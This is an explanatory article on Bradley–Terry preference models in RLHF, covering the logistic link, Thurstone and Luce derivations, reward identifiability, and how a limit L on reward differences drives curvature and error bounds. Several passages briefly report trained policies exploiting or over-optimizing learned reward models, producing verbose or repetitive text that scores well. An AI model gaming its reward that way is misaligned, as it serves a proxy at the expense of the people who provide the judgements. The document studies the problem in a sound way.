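# Bradley–Terry preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the logistic link, its parameter L and estimation error

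## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model that gives each option a number and assumes that the probability of a person picking one option over another depends only on the difference between their numbers. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It is now the usual way to turn people's judgements into a training signal for AI systems in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use RLHF when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a suitable tone, but people can recognize it. People compare outputs, developers fit a numerical score (the reward) to these comparisons, and further training steers the AI system towards outputs with a high reward.

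### One labelled comparison

Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a binary label marking the response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that such positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

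A pairwise label doesn't record how much better the preferred answer seemed, or why. Some early projects asked annotators to grade their preference on an eight-point scale but reduced the grades to a binary signal before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The label also doesn't show that the preferred answer is correct, since both may be wrong and one merely less so. The advantage of comparisons is that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

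RLHF assumes that these choices depend on a reward function r(x, y), which assigns a number to every response y to a prompt x. In an invented example, the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1.2 and the Zuma answer has a reward of −0.2. The logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model converts the reward difference, Δ = 1.4, into a probability of about 0.8 that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The data contain only the choices, not the rewards.

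A reward model computes the reward from a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes a prompt and response together. A toy version might have two entries: whether the answer names the sitting president (1 or 0) and how many sentences it has. The Ramaphosa answer is then (1, 2) and the Zuma answer (0, 1). With weights of 1.6 and −0.2, their rewards are 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and −0.2, as above. In practice the features are internal activations of a language model, 4,096 numbers for Mistral 7B. Much of the theory treats the features as given and estimates only the weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) make this assumption in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and acknowledge that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard early example of RLHF, could also adjust the features during reward training.

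### The three training stages

RLHF uses the reward to change a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Lambert uses the example of a thermostat, whose policy could be to switch the heater on with probability 1 whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model is also a policy. Given the question about South Africa, it might produce the Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.3 and the Zuma answer with probability 0.01.

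The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model trained to continue internet text and train it further on prompts paired with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of extending them. The fine-tuned model usually serves later as the reference policy.

In the second stage, this model generates several responses to each prompt, annotators compare them, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for the whole response instead of predicting the next word.

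The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy generates responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps to raise the score. No person labels anything at this point, so the learned reward stands in for human judgement throughout. The objective is to make

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

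as large as possible, where π is the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are: it is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. A response that the new policy produces four times as often as the reference did contributes ln 4, about 1.39, and the KL coefficient τ sets the price of that departure in units of reward. (Many papers write β for this coefficient.)

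The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy trained hard enough against it can drift towards text that scores well but that people dislike, such as the repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated outputs that Liu and colleagues mention. A larger τ limits this drift, but it also limits real improvement. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

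### Origins and present use

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward to the choices people made. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to general instruction-following with 40 contractors. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised training, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Annotators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

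Preference data are now used in one part of a longer training process. Lambert places them alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Liu and colleagues regard the two as complements because such checks cannot grade helpfulness or tone. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models in production systems.

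The annotator may well be another language model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) lists this option as part of the standard pipeline. One reason to use a model is cost, since Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more and one from a model such as GPT-4o at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have less noise but more bias. The same mathematics applies to both, but a reward fitted to a language model's choices estimates that model's preferences, so collecting more of its labels will not bring the estimate closer to what people want.

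### Single responses and trajectories

In reinforcement learning generally, an action affects what happens next. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of situations and actions. For a thermostat, one might be 65°F, heater on; 67°F, heater on; 70°F, heater off. The thermostat must be judged on the whole sequence because heating now changes later temperatures.

RLHF for language models usually drops this complication and treats the problem as a contextual bandit, in which each round has one situation (the prompt), one action (the complete response) and one reward (the reward model's score). Each prompt is unrelated to the last. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) note in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that this is the common view, though some work treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. The bandit view simplifies long conversations, where an early reply affects later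 ones.

Most of the mathematics also applies to trajectories. Christiano and colleagues summed the predicted rewards over each clip and compared the totals, and Zhu and colleagues extended their bandit results by summing feature vectors over the steps of a trajectory. In both cases, Δ is one total minus the other.

### Likelihood and the log loss

To fit a reward function, we need to measure how well each candidate accounts for the labels. The usual measure is the likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the observed labels. Suppose five people compare the two answers about South Africa and four prefer the Ramaphosa answer. A model that assigns that preference a probability of 0.5 gives the five labels a likelihood of 0.5⁵, about 0.031. A model that assigns it a probability of 0.8 gives them a likelihood of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, about 0.082.

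Maximum likelihood means choosing the model under which the data are most probable. In the example, the estimated probability is 0.8, the observed share. Multiplying the five probabilities assumes that the choices are independent given the rewards. This is an idealization because, as Lambert notes, an annotator's preferences may shift over a long run of examples.

A product of thousands of probabilities is an inconveniently small number, so software adds up logarithms instead and reverses the sign, which turns the search for the highest likelihood into a search for the lowest loss. Let p be the predicted probability that the first response wins, and let z be 1 if the annotator chose it and 0 otherwise. The log loss for one label is

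ℓ = −z ln p − (1 − z) ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.8, a label that agrees with the prediction has a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and a label that disagrees has a loss of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, about seven times as much. With four of the five labels agreeing, the average loss is 0.50. Predicting 0.5 would raise the average to 0.69, and predicting 0.95 would raise it to 0.64, because the loss on the one disagreeing label would be 3.00. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency, so overconfident and underconfident predictions both increase it.

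Most pairs in real datasets appear only once, and a reward model cannot set the preference probability p separately for each. One set of weights produces every reward, and therefore every reward difference and every p. Training adjusts these weights to lower the average loss across the dataset. A label on one prompt can therefore inform the rewards on another, but an error in a weight also affects every response with the corresponding feature.

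### Learning from a fixed dataset

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on different samples of the labels and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This selection rule was crude and hurt performance on some tasks. Drawing the clips from the agent's current behaviour mattered more, because when the agent found a way to score well under a flawed reward, people soon saw the result and could rate it lower.

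Offline preference learning has no such correction, because the learner receives a fixed set of prompts, responses and labels and cannot request more comparisons. This happens, for example, when a developer buys a batch of annotations. A developer who repeats the whole cycle is also in this position between deliveries. Lambert describes contracts under which annotators' work arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat comparison and optimization indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models rather than from later policies.

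More labels of the same kind help when a fixed dataset is too small, but not when it lacks the comparisons that matter. The toy reward has a weight of −0.2 per sentence. If the two responses in every labelled pair are equally long, length cancels out of every reward difference, and a weight of +5 per sentence fits the labels exactly as well as −0.2, however many labels there are. If the fitted weight turns out positive, the third stage of training will push the policy towards long answers, even though the labels provide no evidence for that weight. An online learner could request a few comparisons between long and short answers to find out whether the weight should be positive or negative.

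Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms. They note that optimization changes which responses the policy produces and may favour ones that were rare or absent in the preference data, so accurate predictions on that data guarantee little about the responses the optimized policy produces. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning has this problem too, but its data include numerical rewards for the actions taken, whereas preference data, as Zhu and colleagues point out, give only an order. Coverage describes how well the dataset represents the responses of a target policy. One remedy for poor coverage is pessimism, which means choosing a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward consistent with the data.

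Some experimental evidence suggests that conclusions don't always carry over between the offline and online settings. Çağatan and Akgün started from SimPO, which performs well on fixed comparisons without a reference policy, and built an online counterpart that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from a reference. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. At 2.8 billion, every version of the online method eventually exploited the reward model and failed to beat the supervised starting point, even at low learning rates, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher one. They ran each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes may be chance. The result also concerns only one family of methods, but it is still a reason to analyse the offline problem separately.

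Even where the dataset contains the right comparisons, a binary label gives little information about a reward, which can be any number. In the five-person example, four votes out of five give an estimated Δ of about 1.39. If one more person had preferred the Zuma answer, the estimate would have been 0.41. A larger sample would make the estimate more stable, but the sample size needed depends on Δ itself.

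## The Bradley–Terry formula and its logistic link

The number of labels needed depends on Δ because the Bradley–Terry model maps Δ to the preference probability along a curve that flattens at both ends. The simplest derivation of this curve starts with positive numbers called strengths.

### From strengths to rewards

If response 1 has strength s₁ and response 2 has strength s₂, the probability that a person prefers response 1 is

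p = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

A response with strength 4 beats one with strength 1 in four comparisons out of five. Strengths of 400 and 100 give the same prediction, since only the ratio matters.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) applies the formula to a taste test of four variations of a product. Tasters compared variations 1 and 2 in 140 trials and preferred variation 2 in 112 of them. With the strengths scaled to add up to 1, the maximum likelihood estimates for variations 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. For variation 2 against variation 1, the formula gives 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108) ≈ 0.83, or about 116 wins in 140. Nobody compared variations 3 and 4, but the formula still predicts that tasters would prefer variation 3 about 62% of the time, because it describes all six pairs with only three free numbers (four strengths, less one for the arbitrary scale). This also limits what the formula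 can describe, since six unrelated probabilities would usually not fit any set of four strengths.

Strengths have to be positive, whereas a reward computed as a weighted sum of features can be negative. Setting s = e^r removes the conflict:

p = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r₁) gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = σ(Δ).

The answers about the South African president had rewards of 1.2 and −0.2, so their strengths are 3.32 and 0.82. The probability of 0.80 given earlier is 3.32/(3.32 + 0.82).

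The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Here the odds are p/(1 − p) = s₁/s₂ = e^Δ, and taking logarithms gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Δ.

A reward difference is therefore the log-odds of the preference, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

| Reward difference Δ | Probability of preferring the better response | Odds | Expected contrary labels per 1,000 |
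|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 | 269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 | 119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 55 to 1 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 403 to 1 | 2.5 |

Raising Δ from 0 to 2 changes 381 labels in 1,000. The logistic curve flattens, or saturates, at larger Δ, so raising Δ from 4 to 6 changes only about 16. It therefore takes many comparisons of such a pair to tell those two values apart.

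### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, where there is often no instrument to measure what people taste or smell. In one of their original examples, two judges compare roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Bradley later described their reasoning as a heuristic extension of the biased-coin model from two items to several. Two other lines of work give reasons why people's choices might follow this formula.

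The older one is psychological. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) started from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone proposed that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest version, known as Case V, their standard deviation is the same for every sample and serves as the unit of measurement. The difference between two independent impressions then has a standard deviation of √2. If people prefer sample 1 in 80% of comparisons, the typical values of the two samples differ by 0.84 of these standard deviations, or 1.41 × 0.84 ≈ 1.19 units.

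Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the definition of the psychological scale, because an impression could not be observed independently. He also suggested trying other distributions, one of which produces the Bradley–Terry model.

In 1959, R. Duncan Luce instead derived the formula from an assumption about the choice probabilities themselves. Suppose people choosing among three answers pick A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. Luce's choice axiom implies that if C is removed, the probabilities of A and B become 0.6/0.9 and 0.3/0.9, so the odds of A against B stay at 2 to 1. In general, the probability of choosing an item from a smaller set is its probability in the full set divided by the total for the items that remain. If two items remain, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each item's probability in the full set as its strength.

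Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, set out this proof and many other derivations. They note that Luce expected the axiom to suit simple decisions better than complex ones made in several stages. They also give I. J. Good's 1955 derivation, which requires only that odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Since reward differences are log-odds, the differences for A–B and B–C add up to the difference for A–C.

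Another derivation supports the formula as a default. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the model has the greatest total entropy of all those that give each item the same average score. Entropy measures uncertainty, so in this sense the model assumes as little as possible beyond the items' win totals. In Bradley's taste test, the fitted strengths closely reproduce those totals. They imply 65.99 wins for variation 1, which won 66 comparisons, and 205.03 for variation 2, which won 205. The derivation doesn't show that people choose this way, and Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce doubted whether maximum entropy was a suitable principle for choice.

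### Deriving the logistic link from random noise

Thurstone's account leads to the Bradley–Terry formula if the normal noise is replaced with Gumbel noise. Economists call this kind of account a random utility model. On each occasion, a person's impression of a response is its reward plus a random term, U = r + ε, and the person picks the response with the larger U. A standard Gumbel variable has

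P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

This distribution has a longer right tail than left, with a mean of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 1.28. The derivation has four steps, and s again stands for e^r.

1. Adding the reward shifts the distribution, so P(U₁ ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x − r₁))) = exp(−s₁e^(−x)), and likewise for U₂.
2. Differentiating gives the probability density of U₁, which is s₁e^(−x) exp(−s₁e^(−x)).
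3. Response 1 wins when U₂ falls below U₁. If the two noise terms are independent, we multiply the density of U₁ at x by the probability that U₂ is below x, and integrate over all x. The product is s₁e^(−x) exp(−(s₁ + s₂)e^(−x)).
4. This product equals s₁/(s₁ + s₂) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength s₁ + s₂. Every density integrates to 1, so the integral is s₁/(s₁ + s₂), which is σ(r₁ − r₂).

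The difference between the two noise terms therefore has a logistic distribution, with a standard deviation of π/√3 ≈ 1.81. This sets the scale for rewards. A reward difference of 6 is about 3.3 standard deviations, so the weaker response rarely wins.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with discovering this connection. Thompson and Singh (1967), as summarized by Hamilton and colleagues, gave a possible reason for the Gumbel shape. An impression formed from many small stimuli will be approximately normal if it is their average but, for many common types of stimuli, approximately Gumbel if it is their maximum. An annotator who weighs everything in an answer would be closer to the normal case, and one who reacts to its most striking feature closer to the Gumbel case.

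Yellott gives another reason. If a person chooses from one serving each of coffee, tea and milk, and then from ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise of a common shape, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of ten Gumbel draws is also a Gumbel variable, shifted up by ln 10, and this shift is the same for all three drinks, so it doesn't affect the choice.

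However, a good fit to pairwise data is not evidence of Gumbel noise. Yellott shows that other, rather contrived noise distributions also have logistic differences, and only experiments with three or more options can rule them out. Noise that affects both responses equally can't be detected either, because it doesn't change which one wins. Thurstone gives the example of a judge in a generous mood who thinks better of both handwriting samples. The logistic link therefore needs an assumption only about the difference between the two impressions.

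The derivation also assumes the same amount of noise for every response. Thurstone's more general cases allowed some items to produce more variable impressions than others. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also allows this, by training a language model to output a distribution of quality ratings for each response. It treats Bradley–Terry as the special case in which the noise has a fixed Gumbel shape. If half of annotators love an answer and half dislike it, its distribution can have two peaks, whereas a standard reward model would give the answer one middling score.

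### Logistic and probit links

Normal noise gives the probit link, p = Φ(Δ/c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c sets the units. For c = 1.702, the probit and logistic curves differ by less than one percentage point at every Δ. As this closeness suggests, Bradley found the two models to "give very similar results in applications", and Hamilton and colleagues make the same observation. Yellott mentions a large collection of pairwise data that the logistic link, the probit link and a third alternative fitted about equally well.

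But a difference of less than one percentage point can be very large relative to a tiny probability. The table shows how often the weaker response wins under each link.

| Reward difference Δ | Logistic link | Probit link (c = 1.702) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 1 in 8.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 107 |
| 6 | 1 in 404 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 470 million |

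For large Δ, the probability of an upset falls like e^(−Δ) under the logistic link and roughly like e^(−Δ²/5.8) under the probit link. The log loss from an upset therefore grows in proportion to Δ under the logistic link and roughly in proportion to Δ² under the probit link. If a reward model predicts Δ = 10 and the annotator picks the other response, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, the loss is about 10 under the logistic link and about 20 under the probit link. Occasional mistakes like this therefore affect the fit less under the logistic link.

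The choice of link also affects the reward difference Δ we infer from a near-unanimous preference. If people prefer one response in 99.75% of comparisons, the logistic link gives Δ ≈ 6.0 and the probit link, in the same units, gives Δ ≈ 4.8. The links also disagree about chains of comparisons, where the choice of units doesn't matter. If people prefer A to B at 9 to 1 and B to C at 9 to 1, the logistic link implies that they prefer A to C at 81 to 1, and the probit link implies about 190 to 1. Distinguishing these would take thousands of comparisons of A with C, and a typical preference dataset has only one comparison of a given pair.

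Large reward differences are partly a product of the chosen link, and so is the exponential growth of the error bound with L. The lower bound on the loss's curvature shrinks like e^(−L) because the logistic tail does. With a probit link, the information in a label would shrink even faster as the reward difference grows.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt does not affect the model, because the number cancels in r₁ − r₂. The number can differ from prompt to prompt. *A-IPO* (2025), which presents a training method that accounts for a user's intent, states the general result that choices determine rewards only up to a baseline that may depend on the prompt and intent. Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by setting one reward to zero or making the rewards add up to zero. Zhu and colleagues instead require the weights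 of their linear reward to add up to zero.

The baseline has no effect on the third stage of RLHF. It raises every policy's average reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. It does matter for comparing rewards across prompts, for example when rejecting every answer with a reward below 1. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, notes in its appendix that comparisons give information only about the relative rewards of items connected through the training data. If annotators compare poems with poems and programs with programs, their choices cannot establish whether a particular poem deserves a higher reward than a particular program. A reward model will still assign a number to both, but how those numbers compare depends on how the model generalizes.

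The baseline is also why the theory limits the differences between rewards. A reward model whose outputs for each prompt lie between 100 and 101 has L = 1, as does one whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

The scale of the rewards is also undetermined. If the link has scale a, the preference probability is σ(a(r₁ − r₂)). Multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can only determine the product of a and the reward. In a random utility model, a larger a means less noise, and multiplying both the rewards and the noise by 10 doesn't change which response wins each comparison.

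| Range of rewards | Link scale a | Largest value of aΔ | Most decisive preference possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

The top two rows describe the same model in different units. The Elo system in chess uses a similar change of units. Its ratings are in the thousands and its link scale is about 0.0058, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or Δ ≈ 2.3 in the units used here.

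The link scale and the range of rewards therefore matter statistically only through their product. A theorem that assumes rewards between 0 and R and a link scale of a has L = aR. Setting a = 1, as Zhu and colleagues do, loses nothing as long as the range of rewards can adjust. Shrinking a while the rewards grow to compensate leaves L unchanged, along with any factor of e^L in an error bound. If the range stays fixed, shrinking a reduces L, and moving from the first row of the table to the last in this way means assuming that no response is ever preferred more than 52.5% of the time. If people prefer one response to another with probability 0.998, aΔ must be about 6 to match, whatever units the model uses.

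A separate scale is meaningful only if something other than the choices fixes the size of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, estimates the weight a user gives each of several known reward components and a temperature, 1/a. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number would leave every choice probability unchanged, so the method requires the weights to sum to 1. The temperature then measures how consistent the user's choices are, if the comparisons vary enough to separate the components.

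If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, the coefficient τ on the KL penalty must also be 10 times larger to produce the same policy. A value of τ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model it was used with.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Annotators for InstructGPT ranked several responses to each prompt, and its developers split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The Plackett–Luce model instead assigns a probability to the whole ranking by treating it as a series of choices, first of the best response from all K, then of the best from those left, until all are ranked. Each response is chosen with probability e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the responses still available. If A, B and C have strengths (e^r) of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.38. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.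 Zhu and colleagues show that if rankings follow Plackett–Luce, both the full-ranking MLE and the pairwise method converge to the true reward weights, but the full-ranking MLE is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that its variance is smaller when there are many rankings. The pairwise method treats the pairs as separate evidence, even though a ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. Their finite-sample error bound for the full-ranking MLE gets worse as K grows, though they think this probably reflects a loose proof. The efficiency gain also depends on a stronger assumption, since pairwise choices can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly while choices among three responses violate Plackett–Luce.

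## How a limit on reward differences bounds the probabilities and the curvature

Theorems about learning from comparisons usually assume that the rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most some number L. Any finite set of responses satisfies this for some L, but the error bounds depend on L through e^L, so raising L from 4 to 8 can make a bound more than 50 times larger.

### The range of preference probabilities

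The logistic link is increasing, so a larger reward difference always means a larger preference probability. If Δ lies between −L and L, the probability lies between σ(−L) and σ(L). The lower end is

β = σ(−L) = 1/(1 + e^L),

and since σ(L) = 1 − σ(−L), the upper end is 1 − β. With L = 2, for example, every preference probability lies between 0.119 and 0.881.

Solving for L gives

L = ln((1 − β)/β),

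so we can also start from the probabilities. If people never prefer one response to another by more than 99 to 1, then β = 0.01 and L = ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Allowing odds of 999 to 1 raises L to 6.9, and each further factor of ten adds another 2.3.

The most one-sided pair determines L, however rare it is. Suppose most answers to a prompt are about equally good, but one possible answer is in the wrong language and loses 9,999 comparisons out of 10,000 to the best one. Then L must be at least 9.2. The assumption normally covers every possible response, including those missing from the dataset. It applies to the candidate reward functions as well as the true one. For example, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires every reward function the learner considers to stay between 0 and a constant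 R, and assumes the true reward is one of them.

Developers rarely impose such a limit. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, describe it as a standard assumption that researchers typically use for analysis but do not enforce in practice. They do not enforce it either, so their theorem covers a constrained version of the method they ran.

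### Why the theory needs a limit

Without a limit, the maximum likelihood estimate may not exist. Suppose five people compare the two answers about the South African president and all five prefer the Ramaphosa answer. The average log loss is ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 0.127 at Δ = 2, 0.018 at Δ = 4 and 0.0025 at Δ = 6. It keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum. Even if the true preference probability is only 0.8, all five people choose the Ramaphosa answer about 33% of the time. With a limit of L = 6, the estimate is finite, but it equals 6 because of the assumed limit, not because of the labels.

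A reward model with shared weights is less prone to this problem, because labels on other pairs also constrain the weights. The problem can still occur if some set of weights predicts every label in the dataset correctly, since scaling those weights up then keeps lowering the loss.

The limit also keeps the loss on a single label finite. The largest possible loss is −ln β and the smallest is −ln(1 − β), so they differ by exactly L. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* to show that the losses of a candidate reward and the true reward on any single label differ by at most L.

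This matters because a learner can measure only the average loss on its own dataset, while the theory concerns the expected loss on new labels. Suppose the weaker of two responses wins one comparison in 1,000, and a candidate reward function rates the stronger one higher by 5,000. The candidate's expected loss is about 5 per label, compared with 0.008 for the true reward. But in about 61% of datasets of 500 labels, the weaker response never wins, and the candidate's loss is practically zero. A limit of L = 7 excludes this candidate. Without some such restriction, a good fit to the data would be little evidence of a low expected loss.

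Some methods skip the log loss and compute the log-odds from the observed share of wins. If a response wins a share f of its comparisons, the estimate of Δ is ln(f/(1 − f)), which is infinite when f = 1. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, deal with this by clipping, which means replacing any share outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. They assume that each reward lies between −L and L. In their notation two rewards can therefore differ by 2L, and the clipping interval is

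1/(1 + e^(2L)) to e^(2L)/(1 + e^(2L)).

If every reward is between −3 and 3, two rewards differ by at most 6. A response that wins five comparisons out of five then gets an estimated win probability of 0.9975 instead of 1, and estimated log-odds of 6 instead of infinity. The algorithm adds up weighted log-odds from many pairs, so a single infinite value would make the sum unusable.

Clipping can't increase the error if the assumption holds, because the true probability is inside the interval and clipping can only move an estimate closer to that probability. If the assumption is wrong, clipping creates an error that more data won't remove. For example, if the true difference is 8 and the limit is 6, the estimate approaches 6 as the number of labels grows.

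### The curvature of the log loss

The effect of L on accuracy comes from the curvature of the log loss. With z = 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, the loss for one label is

ℓ = ln(1 + e^Δ) − zΔ.

This is the earlier formula, −z ln p − (1 − z) ln(1 − p), with σ(Δ) in place of p. Its first derivative with respect to Δ is

e^Δ/(1 + e^Δ) − z = p − z,

the predicted probability minus the label. Since z is a constant, differentiating again gives

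σ′(Δ) = e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ))² = p(1 − p).

The curvature of the log loss doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose. It equals the slope of the link, a special property of the logistic function. With a probit link, the curvature would depend on the annotator's choice.

The more sharply the loss curves at its minimum, the faster it rises on either side, and the narrower the range of values of Δ that fit the data almost equally well. For n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)) when n is large. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels if the responses are evenly matched, and about 40,500 if the true difference is 6.

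To find the range of the curvature, Chen and colleagues rewrite it as

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

The curvature is 1/4 when p = 1/2 and falls as p moves away from 1/2 in either direction. Its minimum is therefore at the ends of the permitted range, where p is β or 1 − β:

β(1 − β) = e^L/(1 + e^L)² = 1/(2 + e^L + e^(−L)).

This minimum is the curvature floor, and its inverse is κ = 2 + e^L + e^(−L).

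| L | β | Curvature floor | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.0180 | 0.0177 | 57 |
| 6 | 0.00247 | 0.00247 | 405 |
| 8 | 0.000335 | 0.000335 | 2,983 |

The exponential decline in the curvature floor only becomes severe for larger limits. Going from L = 1 to L = 2 roughly halves the floor, whereas going from 6 to 8 divides it by more than 7, close to e². For large L, the floor is close to β because 1 − β is close to 1. An evenly matched pair has a curvature of 0.25, so at L = 6, about 100 labels on the most one-sided pair provide as much information about Δ as one label on an evenly matched pair.

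The floor is a worst case, and a dataset may contain few pairs close to it. If 90% of pairs have a reward difference of 1 and 10% have a difference of 6, the average curvature is 0.177, about 72 times the floor for L = 6. Some analyses use this local curvature to obtain better bounds.

Zhang and colleagues define κ slightly differently, using the largest true reward difference among the possible comparisons instead of an assumed limit. The two definitions agree if some pair's reward difference equals the limit. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier analyses often treated κ as a harmless constant, although it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The dependence can also be hard to spot in a published result. In a footnote, Chen and Tan explain that the "universal constants" in their bounds depend on L, which they treat as known and fixed.

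### From probability error to reward error

Let Δ be the true difference and Δ̂ the estimate. By the mean value theorem, the average slope of the link between these two points equals its slope at some point ξ between them:

σ(Δ̂) − σ(Δ) = σ′(ξ)(Δ̂ − Δ).

If Δ and Δ̂ are both between −L and L, then so is ξ, and the slope there is at least 1/κ and at most 1/4. Therefore

4 × probability error ≤ reward error ≤ κ × probability error,

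where both errors are absolute values.

Suppose the estimated probability is off by 0.001. Near Δ = 0, where the slope is 1/4, the resulting error in the estimated reward difference is 0.004. At Δ = 6, where the slope is 0.00247, it is about 0.4, a hundred times as large. The exact size depends on the direction of the error because the curve bends. Underestimating the probability by 0.001 lowers the estimated difference by 0.34, and overestimating it by 0.001 raises the difference by 0.52. Overestimating it by 0.0025 would take the probability to 1 and the estimated difference to infinity, unless a limit prevents this.

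Accurate predictions are weak evidence of accurate rewards. If the true reward difference is 6 and a reward model estimates it as 10, the error of 4 changes the predicted probability only from 0.9975 to 0.99995. Zhang and colleagues use a pair of differences like this to illustrate saturation.

The conversion also works for judgements of single responses. Wei and colleagues estimate a response's cost, such as how unsafe it is, from repeated yes-or-no labels. In their model, the probability of a "high cost" label is σ(c), where the cost c lies between −C and C. They average the labels, clip the average to the range from σ(−C) to σ(C), and invert the link to estimate c. Inverting the link can multiply any error in the clipped average by up to (1 + e^C)(1 + e^(−C)) = 2 + e^C + e^(−C), which is κ with C in place of L.

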